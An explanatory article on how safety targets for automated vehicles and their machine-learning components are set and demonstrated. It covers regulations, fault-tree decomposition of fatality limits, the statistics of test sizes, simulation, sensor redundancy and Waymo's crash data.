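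A fixed limit allows developers to stop reducing risk too early, while requiring only that risk be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) allows them to release something that isn't safe enough. In 2021, a group of German safety engineers proposed that developers of safety-critical AI components should use both standards. Developers would support the top claim, that the component is sufficiently safe, with two claims that have separate evidence. The first is that the component meets a numerical target at a stated confidence level, and the second is that the remaining risk is ALARP.

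One example is a mobile robot that carries goods around a factory. A forklift driver watches whether people nearby have noticed the vehicle and are giving way, perhaps with a hand gesture, and the robot needs a learned component to do the same. The dangerous error is detecting a gesture that nobody made, because the robot then drives on towards someone who expects it to stop. The target for this error is a rate of no more than one in *N* cases, where *N* comes from a fixed criterion such as MEM or from a comparison with human forklift drivers.

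The engineers divide the component's life into five phases and assign each phase to the claim it can support.

| Phase | Supports the numerical target | Supports ALARP |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | yes | yes |
| Construction (training the model) | no | yes |
| Analysis (studying its errors in order to improve it) | no | yes |
| Testing | yes | no |
| Operation | yes | yes |

Developers can't use training and analysis to show that the component meets its target, because they are still changing it and have fitted it to the data they are looking at. For the final test they need fresh data that represent the robot's real surroundings. That test doesn't help make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), because it is meant to measure the component, not improve it. If the developers used the results to improve the model, they would need new data to test it again.

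To show that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the engineers suggest that developers track how much each activity improves the model and stop when the improvement no longer justifies the effort. For example, developers testing different training settings would continue while the results keep getting noticeably better. The engineers do not require a particular type of network or number of training rounds, because nobody knows which values would be enough and the technology changes too quickly for a fixed list.

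To show that the target is still met during operation, developers have to check whether conditions still match the ones they tested. If the factory changes its lighting or hires people who gesture differently, the test result may no longer apply. For ALARP, developers collect data to improve the component. They also detect situations in which it is unusually uncertain, so that the robot can slow down.

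One of the two claims will normally require more work than the other. If the component meets its target easily, ALARP determines how much further the developers must reduce the risk. If they have taken every reasonable measure and the component still misses its target, they can spend more than would normally be reasonable or not release it. They can't use their earlier effort to justify relaxing the target.

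The engineers acknowledge that a critic could attack either claim. Too little is yet known about which measures work to be sure that a developer chose the best ones, and the numerical targets are based on little practical experience. The engineers recommend using operational data to test both parts of the argument. They also suggest applying the same structure to conventional software, where developers follow lists of recommended methods with little evidence of how much each one reduces risk.

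The proposal argues convincingly that developers need both claims, but it does not set *N*. The engineers say that how to derive *N* depends on the function and its use, so they assume someone has already derived it. For road vehicles, one might expect the law to provide the starting figure.

### What regulators require

Among the European, British and UN rules that developers commonly cite, only *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives a figure for overall risk, in a footnote. The regulation covers the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles. It defines an unreasonable risk as one that is higher overall than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers must set their own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. According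 to the footnote, an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation "could be considered", based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to an absence of unreasonable risk.

For a fleet of a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year, a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour means 30 deaths a year. The same hourly rate is stricter per kilometre at higher speeds. It allows one death in 200 million kilometres at an average of 20 km/h, and one in a billion at 100 km/h.

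It is instructive to compare this figure with the other limits for a passenger who rides 300 hours a year:

| Limit | Deaths per year | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, upper boundary for the public | 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| EU, indicative figure | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| MEM | 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

The comparison is rough because the EU figure counts everyone who dies in a crash involving the vehicle, including pedestrians, whereas the other three describe the risk to one person. The table assumes the passenger is the only possible victim, which overstates the passenger's risk under the EU figure. Even so, a car at the EU figure would probably fall in the range where HSE would ask whether its makers could reasonably do more.

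*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) is guidance from the European Commission's research centre on how manufacturers can comply. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that the footnote is only an example. They suggest comparing a robotaxi with taxis, an automated shuttle with buses, and a vehicle that travels between freight hubs with trucks. A manufacturer could count deaths per kilometre or per trip, or use injuries, collisions or impact energy.

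Ciuffo and colleagues also explain why the EU-wide average may be a poor limit for a particular vehicle. It doesn't reflect where or how the vehicle will drive, and accidents are under-reported and inconsistently defined. It also doesn't separate careful drivers from the rest, and drivers in fatal accidents are not typical of competent and careful ones. Nor does it show which accidents modern safety technology could have prevented. In their voluntary guidance, they suggest that manufacturers compensate with a stricter threshold. Manufacturers may also consider that the public is less willing to accept crashes by automated vehicles, and it may be good practice to tighten the criterion over time.

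The EU regulation sets fixed requirements for particular situations as well as an overall rate. For instance, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A manufacturer can't offset a failure in one of these situations with a good average elsewhere. The overall rate covers the remaining risk from rare situations that have no specific requirement.

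*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left the footnote unchanged. Most of the new material concerns automated valet parking, where a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. Such a car must avoid "all collisions" with road users or obstacles in its path, with no tolerated failure rate. This is easier to demand of a slow car in a car park than of one on a city street. But the tests use the smallest road user that the manufacturer specifies the car can detect, so the manufacturer partly determines what "all" covers in a test.

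In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles. The Act gives no failure rate for either aim. Cars that mostly replaced train journeys could meet the first aim but not the second, because they would add traffic to the roads.

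The UN's member countries adopted two texts in June 2026 because they work under two separate treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to Regulation No. 185 (United Nations, 2026). It fails if more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, and it can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month.

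Neither text appears to set a tolerable failure rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, describes an approach based on a safety case rather than a "single, bright-line performance metric". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said that both drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on strict tests with pass marks.

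The drafters left room for disagreement about what a "competent and careful" driver is. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it determined that driver's level of safety, allowing for national differences. Under the proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer could model a reference driver and compare the car with it, or define how a competent and careful driver behaves and check that the car does the same. Only the first approach leads directly to a number. The official interpretation isn't settled, since GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a guidance document for the UN forum's session in November 2026. Countries may also add their own rules. China's representative said its national regulation would build on the global one with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

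Manufacturers therefore have to propose most of the numbers themselves and persuade an authority to accept them. They can suit the limit to the vehicle, but they also benefit if the limit is loose.

### From a limit on the car to a limit on the model

A limit of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour applies to the whole vehicle, but the developers of its pedestrian detector need to know how many pedestrians the detector may miss. To find out, they trace how a miss could lead to a death and estimate the probability of each step.

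*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* describes a systematic way to set a tolerable failure rate. Engineers start with a hazard and operability study, in which they ask what would happen if each of the system's functions gave too much, too little or the wrong output. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Where an accident requires several failures at once, they multiply the probabilities of those failures.

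A very small fault tree is enough to show the method. All the following inputs are invented:

- The car has a critical encounter, such as a person stepping into the road, 0.1 times per hour.
- A second channel, perhaps a radar that can trigger the brakes without the learned model, fails in one encounter in 1,000.
- If the model and the second channel both miss the person, the encounter is fatal one time in ten.

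Let *p* be the share of encounters that the model misses. A death requires an encounter, a miss by the model, a failure of the second channel and a fatal outcome, so:

$$0.1 \times p \times 0.001 \times 0.1 \leq 10^{-7}$$

This gives *p* ≤ 0.01. The model may miss 1% of critical encounters, a figure that developers could hope to achieve and test.

The calculation assumes that the second channel is no more likely to fail when the model has just missed someone. This may be false. Heavy rain affects cameras and can weaken radar echoes, and a parked van hides a child from both. Suppose the second channel fails in 10% of the encounters that the model misses. The calculation becomes:

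$$0.1 \times p \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \leq 10^{-7}$$

The model may now miss only 0.01% of encounters, a hundred times fewer.

Testing the two channels separately would not reveal this problem. If the model misses 1,000 people in 100,000 encounters and the second channel misses 100, both channels meet their original requirements of 1% and one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both channels should miss the same person about once. But all 100 of the second channel's failures could be among the 1,000 encounters that the model missed. The second channel would then fail in 10% of those encounters, as in the revised calculation, and the car would kill people at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times the limit. The developers need to test the second channel on the encounters that the model misses.

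Ciuffo and colleagues accept this kind of decomposition if the system's architecture gives reason to believe that the individual weaknesses are to some degree statistically independent. A radar with conventional software would support that belief more than a second camera with a similar model would, but neither would justify assuming independence without measuring it.

The calculation also assigns the entire limit to one kind of accident, although the car can kill people in other ways. It may brake for a pedestrian who isn't there and cause a rear-end collision, plan a bad turn, or suffer a hardware fault or a cyberattack. ISO 26262 allows random hardware faults to violate each ASIL D safety goal up to 10⁻⁸ times per hour. If every violation were fatal, ten such goals at their limits would use up the whole 10⁻⁷ limit. Developers therefore have to divide the limit among the causes before they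 calculate *p*.

Changing one input at a time in the original example shows how much each matters:

| Change to the original example | Encounters the model may miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Missed people together get only a tenth of the overall limit | 0.1% |
| Critical encounters occur once an hour | 0.1% |
| Half of the encounters that both channels miss are fatal | 0.2% |
| The second channel fails in 10% of the model's misses | 0.01% |
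| The car drives slowly enough that only one in 100 is fatal | 10% |

The last row shows that a better model isn't always the best way to meet the limit. Slowing the car so that collisions are less often fatal relaxes the requirement tenfold, and it also gives both channels more time to detect the person. The developers might find this much cheaper than reducing the model's misses by the same factor.

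Developers can also abuse this flexibility. Suppose the model misses 2% of encounters instead of the permitted 1%. If the developers halve their estimate of how often critical encounters occur, from 0.1 to 0.05 per hour, the model passes without any change to the car. The new estimate may be justified, since the old one could have been too cautious, but a reviewer who sees only the final calculation can't tell. The safety case should therefore record when the developers fixed each input, what data they used, and whether they already knew the model's test results.

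## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

In the fault-tree example, the model is allowed to miss at most 1% of critical encounters, and the whole car is allowed to cause at most one death in ten million hours. Supporting the claim about the model at 95% confidence would take about 300 representative encounters without a miss. Supporting the claim about the car at the same confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death.

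### Testing without a failure

Suppose a detector may fail in at most one case in 500, so its limit *p* is 0.002. A detector exactly at that limit passes a single test with probability 0.998, and *n* independent tests in a row with probability 0.998ⁿ. That is 37% for 500 tests, 14% for 1,000 and 5% for 1,497. A worse detector has even less chance of passing them all. Developers who want 95% confidence therefore choose enough tests that a detector at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of getting through by luck. For any limit *p* and confidence level *C*:

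$$(1-p)^{n} \leq 1-C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With *p* = 0.002, this gives 1,497 tests at 95% confidence and 4,601 at 99.99%.

When the limit *p* is small, the number of tests that must be passed without a failure for 95% confidence is about 3/*p*, because the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p* and the logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It can also be used to find the limit from the number of tests. If a detector passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000.

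Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra tests than tightening the limit on the failure rate. Going from 95% to 99.99% confidence takes about three times as many tests, and cuts the chance of wrongly passing a detector whose failure rate is at the limit from one in 20 to one in 10,000. Tightening the limit from one in 500 to one in 500,000 takes a thousand times as many tests.

If a system fails at a rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without a failure is e^(−*λt*). To show with confidence *C* that the rate is no higher than *λ*, the developers therefore need *t* = −ln(1 − *C*)/*λ* hours without a failure. The EU's indicative figure for deaths is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and showing with 95% confidence that a system meets it takes about 30 million failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 3.4 years to drive that many hours, and at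 50 km/h it would cover 1.5 billion kilometres.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that ISO 21448 contains the same formula with distance in place of time. The standard doesn't prescribe a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence would take 4.6 times the distance in the standard's example, which they say gives 67% confidence. (The factor of 4.6 fits 63%, the confidence level at which the car has to drive only the average distance between failures at the failure-rate limit.) In a German example, human drivers have one collision every 3.85 million kilometres. To show at 95% confidence that an automated car collides no more often, its developers need about 11.5 million collision-free kilometres, or 11.6 million if they use the rule of three.

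All these figures assume that the tests are independent. Suppose 1,500 video frames show only 50 different stop signs, with 30 frames of each, and the detector either finds a sign in all 30 frames or misses it in all 30. The developers then have 50 tests, not 1,500. Passing them all supports a claim that the detector misses at most about 6% of signs, instead of 0.2%.

### Testing with failures

A few failures don't necessarily sink the claim, but the developers then need more tests. If a detector fails *k* times in *n* tests, its upper limit is the value of *p* that solves:

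$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j} = 1-C$$

The left side is the probability that a detector with failure rate *p* fails at most *k* times. The solution is called the exact binomial bound. If *C* is 95%, it is the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of *k* or fewer failures. When *k* is zero, the equation reduces to the earlier formula. One failure in 1,497 tests raises the limit from one in 500 to about one in 316.

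Developers can also decide in advance to allow some failures. The table shows how many tests they then need to establish with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 500. The last column gives the chance that a detector passes if it fails once in 1,000 cases, half the limit.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance that the better detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,497 | 22% |
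| 1 | about 2,370 | 31% |
| 2 | about 3,150 | 39% |
| 5 | about 5,250 | 57% |
| 10 | about 8,480 | 77% |

Developers who choose the shortest test therefore run a high risk that a good detector won't pass. A detector with half the permitted failure rate usually won't, and to have a 95% chance of passing, a detector must fail no more than about once in 30,000 cases. The confidence level limits only the risk to the public that a bad detector will pass.

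Developers must choose their row before they start. Suppose they plan 1,497 tests, see one failure, and decide to continue to 2,371 in the hope of seeing no more. A detector exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again. Betschinske and colleagues rule out extending a standard test for this reason.

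Sequential tests let developers check results as they arrive, because the stopping rules account for repeated checks. They help most when failures occur, since one failure doesn't force the developers to start again. However, Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, the best-known sequential test can need less driving than a failure-free test only if its designers accept at least a 92% chance of rejecting a system with the lower failure rate that the test is meant to detect.

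### Confidence is not the probability of safety

A detector that passes a test at 95% confidence may have a higher or lower than 95% probability of meeting its failure-rate limit. That probability depends partly on what share of the detectors that developers submit meet their limits.

Suppose developers test 100 detectors with the 1,497-case test. Ten are excellent and have a 95% chance of passing, while the other 90 are just over the limit and have a 5% chance. On average, 9.5 excellent detectors and 4.5 bad ones pass, so a detector that has passed has only a 68% probability of meeting the limit. If only one detector in 100 were excellent, that probability would be 16%, even with the same test and confidence level.

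To get a probability that this particular detector is safe, developers need Bayesian statistics. They start with a prior, a distribution that describes how likely they think each possible failure rate is, and use the test results to update it. The simplest prior treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* tests without a failure, the probability that the rate is at most *p* is then:

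$$1-(1-p)^{n+1}$$

With this prior, 1,496 failure-free tests give a 95% probability that the detector's failure rate is within the limit of one in 500. Meeting the same limit with 95% confidence takes almost exactly as many tests, so the two claims are easy to confuse. But the match depends on an odd assumption, because someone who holds this prior is 99.8% sure before testing that the failure rate is above one in 500.

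The number of tests required depends on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians often use when they want the data to dominate, puts more weight on low failure rates than the flat prior does and requires only about 960 tests. The detector is the same under both priors, so Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics doesn't by itself justify less testing. They recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to turn expert knowledge or experience with earlier systems into a better one.

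### What conservative Bayesian inference asks for

Few engineers could honestly give a full probability distribution for their prior beliefs about a failure rate. Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for people who can state only part of one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that infinitely many priors may fit a partial belief, and that the method uses whichever gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

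Suppose an assessor has a probability *θ* that the detector's failure rate is at most *ε*, a value well below the required limit *b*. The worst prior consistent with this belief puts all of *θ* exactly at *ε*, where a good detector is most likely to fail a test. It puts the rest just above *b*, where a bad detector is hardest to catch. After *n* tests without a failure, the probability that the detector meets its limit is at least:

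$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^{n}}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^{n}+(1-\theta)(1-b)^{n}}$$

An assessor who is 90% sure that the detector fails at most once in 5,000 cases needs 415 failure-free tests to become 95% sure that it meets a limit of one failure in 500 cases. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 2,854, nearly twice as many as the ordinary test requires. The method saves testing only for assessors who already have good reason to trust the system.

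It also requires a belief about a failure rate lower than the limit. If the assessor can say only "I'm 90% sure it meets the limit", the worst prior puts good detectors just within the limit and bad ones just over it, so their failure rates are practically the same. No number of passed tests can distinguish them, and the assessor's guaranteed probability stays at 90%.

Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. They argue that prior knowledge could substantially reduce the testing needed if the car's design gives strong grounds for expecting it to be safe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that the method could make the required testing feasible for an assessor who starts with fairly high confidence. But someone has to justify that confidence. A proof about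 a simple braking monitor might help, but the developers' general optimism wouldn't.

The formula still assumes that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, relax this assumption by also asking how confident the assessor is that one failure makes the next more likely, or less likely. An assessor who can't rule out dependence between tests therefore has to justify that confidence as well.

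### Rates too low to test before release

Three well-known papers applied this kind of arithmetic to systems whose failures can kill. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A system at that limit would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

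Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar result with a Bayesian argument. If engineers have no useful prior knowledge, a system that has run for *t* hours without a failure has only an even chance of surviving another *t* hours. Engineers would have to watch the system run without a failure for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, before they could expect an even chance of it surviving another billion.

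Limits for road vehicles are less extreme, but still very hard to test. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An automated fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same fleet would need 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years to estimate its death rate to within 20%.

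Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, repeat the exercise for Germany, where there were four road deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, or one every 250 million. Showing that automated cars match that rate takes 750 million kilometres without a death. They suppose that the public wants automated cars to be at least ten times safer, and that perception errors may account for at most half of the risk. If humans label one image for every ten metres driven, developers need at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. These would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year.

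The cost estimate depends heavily on assuming that people must label every image. A developer needs labels to find out how often the perception system was wrong when nothing happened, but not to notice a fatal crash. Cheaper labels wouldn't reduce the distance the cars must drive, though. Counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 100, but the claim would then be about injuries.

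According to Betschinske and colleagues, a draft of ISO/TS 5083 suggests about as much road testing for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions as for today's driver assistance. The usual calculation would require far more, because a driver no longer catches the car's mistakes.

### Starting again after a software change

Another problem with long tests is that if the car fails, its developers will want to correct the fault, and the kilometres already driven will have tested a different version of the software. Betschinske and colleagues have the developers start a new test after such a fix. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* likewise requires the test results to come from the same software version as the claim.

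This caution is reasonable for a learned model because retraining can introduce new errors. The old record is still relevant, since most behaviour probably stays the same, but the failure-free formula has no term for how likely that is.

Frequent updates make a low failure rate much harder to demonstrate. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving non-stop accumulates about 730,000 hours in a month. If its developers release new software every month and count only the current version's hours, a month without a death supports an upper limit of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour. That is about 40 times higher than 10⁻⁷, and the count starts again from zero with the next release.

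One way to use the older record is to model its trend. Zhao and colleagues fitted software reliability growth models to 51 months of public road tests by Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis in the US, to study how often a human driver took over as the software changed. They see these models as an aid to planning tests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* is also cautious about relying on the trend, because reliability doesn't have to improve with every release, and it still calls for some road testing of each version.

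Developers can also replay recorded sensor data through the new software instead of driving every route again. Betschinske and colleagues accept this if the developers have validated the replay and changed only the software. A new or repositioned camera would have recorded different images. Replay also can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the new software had steered or braked differently.

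### Learning from near misses

Collisions are rare but near misses are not, so developers can try to estimate the collision rate from how close the near misses came. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate rare floods from records of ordinary high water, gives a formula for the tail of a distribution. If *X* measures how dangerous an event was, and the developers study only events above a high threshold *u*, then approximately:

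$$P(X>x \mid X>u) = \left(1+\xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here *σ* sets the scale of the tail and *ξ* sets its shape. A positive *ξ* means very extreme events are relatively common, while a negative *ξ* means the tail stops at some maximum.

Suppose a car drives a million kilometres and has to brake harder than 4 m/s² 100 times. It would crash if it needed to brake harder than 8 m/s². If the developers fit *σ* = 0.5 and *ξ* = 0, the formula becomes e^(−(*x*−*u*)/*σ*), and about one hard braking in 3,000 would end in a crash. That is one crash every 30 million kilometres, a distance 30 times longer than the developers drove to get the estimate.

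The weak point of this estimate is *ξ*, which has a standard error of about 0.1 with only 100 events. With the same *σ*, there would be a crash every 3.6 million kilometres if *ξ* were 0.1 and every 98 billion if it were −0.1. Refitting *σ* for each value would narrow this range, but the estimate would still depend on the shape of a tail that the developers have barely observed.

Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and colleagues applied the method to real driving data and predicted collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, using much less driving than a failure-free test would have needed. The predictions varied considerably with the choice of danger measure.

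Extrapolation also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible when a car brakes slightly late. But if a car crashes because it fails to detect a pedestrian, its earlier near misses may have given no warning, because in all of them it detected the other road user and reacted.

### Simulation

A simulator can put a car through dangerous situations thousands of times without hurting anyone. To turn the results into a failure rate, developers multiply how often each situation occurs on the road by how often the car fails in it, then add up the products. They can simulate rare dangers more often than they occur, as long as they correct for this afterwards. If a child runs out in one real encounter in 10,000 but in half of the simulated ones, each simulated failure of this kind counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. But if the true frequency is one in 1,000, that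 part of the calculated failure rate is ten times too low, no matter how many simulations the developers run.

*TeraSim* (2025) estimated a crash rate by simulating ordinary traffic instead of a list of prepared scenarios. In about 6,000 runs, Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as the average human driver. The simulator gave the software perfect information about its surroundings, so the result covers planning errors but not camera errors. Such a high crash rate is also easy to measure, since it would show up in a road test within days. Confirming a rate below that of human drivers would take many more runs and a much more accurate simulator.

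Perception is a major part of the problem. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of differences between simulated and real tests, counts 105 studies of perception, 56 of them on cameras. A detector may recognise simulated pedestrians well but real ones badly, or the other way round, and running more simulations won't show which.

Tests built from selected scenarios also pose a problem because nobody knows how many kilometres of driving a passed scenario is equivalent to. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) finds that most statistical work on self-driving cars concerns miles driven, although industry increasingly tests with scenarios. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed all these methods and concluded that none can fully replace road testing. They also found no agreed threshold for how much of real driving a set of scenarios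 must cover.

### Redundant sensors and the BMW method

Developers may need far less test data for a car with several independent ways of detecting a pedestrian, because they can test each one separately and multiply the failure probabilities. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW used this idea for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

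In a simplified example, a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar each look for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if at least two of them find one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. The BMW authors estimate each failure probability as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the average under a flat prior, which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is:

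$$p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1\times10^{-5}$$

Testing the whole system without using knowledge of its design would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate. The BMW paper therefore puts the reduction in testing at a factor of 100.

This is an average estimate, not an upper confidence limit. If the developers use the 95% upper limit for each sensor instead, the result is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, nearly six times as high. The chance that all three limits hold may then be as low as 85%, because each may be wrong 5% of the time.

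The assumption of independence matters more. If the two sensors that failed had missed the same pedestrian, each sensor's total would be unchanged, but the car would have failed once in 1,000 encounters, about 90 times the calculated rate. Even if the developers find no joint misses, 1,000 encounters can only show that the rate of joint misses is below about three in 1,000. Only the assumption of independence lowers that figure to one in 90,000.

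Gottschalk and colleagues show that a single driving system needs 15 billion failure-free kilometres to demonstrate, at 95% confidence, that it meets a tolerable rate of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal failures per kilometre. Two independent systems, either of which can prevent the accident, need only about 260,000 kilometres each. The team then trained neural networks with different data and designs to see whether their errors were independent. Even the most different networks had errors with a correlation close to 0.6. With that correlation, the two driving systems would fail together about 42,000 times as often as the tolerable rate allows.

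Those experiments used small pictures of letters, objects and digits, so 0.6 isn't an estimate for a camera and a radar. When networks saw the same digit from different angles, their errors were less correlated but still far from independent. Special training could remove the average correlation but made the individual networks worse. Butler and Finelli had raised the same objection for conventional software, arguing that engineers can't assume separately written programs fail independently, and that showing independence at very low failure rates takes as much testing as the engineers hoped to save.

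The BMW paper presents its example as a first analysis, and its full method doesn't assume independence. The method covers one hazardous scenario at a time, such as a stationary vehicle partly blocking the lane. Engineers list what might affect each sensor, including the other vehicle's position and angle, the car's speed and the rain. They then vary several of these factors at once on a test track, because some matter only in combination. In a worked example with artificial data, 96 runs designed this way revealed an interaction between speed and angle that 100 runs changing one factor at a time could not have detected.

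The engineers then draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities influence which. Rain, for instance, shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and also makes the road slippery, so the diagram has to link the two effects. Customers' existing cars provide data on how often the conditions occur, while test cars with the new sensors provide data on performance. The engineers then simulate many random combinations, calculate the resulting collisions and injuries, and compare the total with the tolerable risk. They also check which inputs affect the result most, to decide where to collect more data.

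This makes much better use of the data than waiting for crashes, but the claim then depends on the diagram being correct rather than on the number of kilometres driven. If the engineers overlook a condition that affects two sensors, the simulation will treat the sensors' failures as more independent than they are, and running it longer won't correct the mistake. The published numbers illustrate the calculation and aren't estimates of how safe the BMW system is.

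### Waymo's record on the road

Once a company has released its driverless cars, every trip adds evidence about their failure rate. Waymo publishes data on crashes during its taxis' driverless trips in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, which totaled 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. It compares the number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

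The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method, with the human rate treated as known. Waymo also uses this method for its crash rates.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
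| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance can't explain reductions this large. The injury result has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study that found an 80% reduction over 7.1 million miles. Insurance claims, a separate source of data, show a similar pattern. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

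Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. For human drivers, Waymo also counts the vehicles involved in crashes, because its own figures count each of its vehicles in a crash. Counting crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe, since a police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average.

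Estimates based on less data are less certain. Waymo's table shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten, zero crashes is strong evidence that Waymo's fleet is safer. The benefit also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48%.

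Waymo's benchmark is the average driver, including drunk and distracted ones, so the results don't show directly how the cars compare with a competent and careful driver. The results also leave out freeways, and analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). They also pool many software versions. Waymo says the figures measure its effect on current crash rates and don't establish that a new release is safe enough, which it assesses separately before release.

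Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report fatal crashes separately. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would mean 3.6 deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. This national rate is only a rough guide because it includes rural roads and freeways. Compared with it, a record with no deaths would be just enough to conclude at 95% confidence that Waymo's cars have a lower death rate, but even one death would be too many to support that conclusion.

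The EU's limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would be even harder to confirm. Confirming it would take 30 million hours of driving even with no deaths, and the taxis have driven only about 18 million hours if they average 15 mph.

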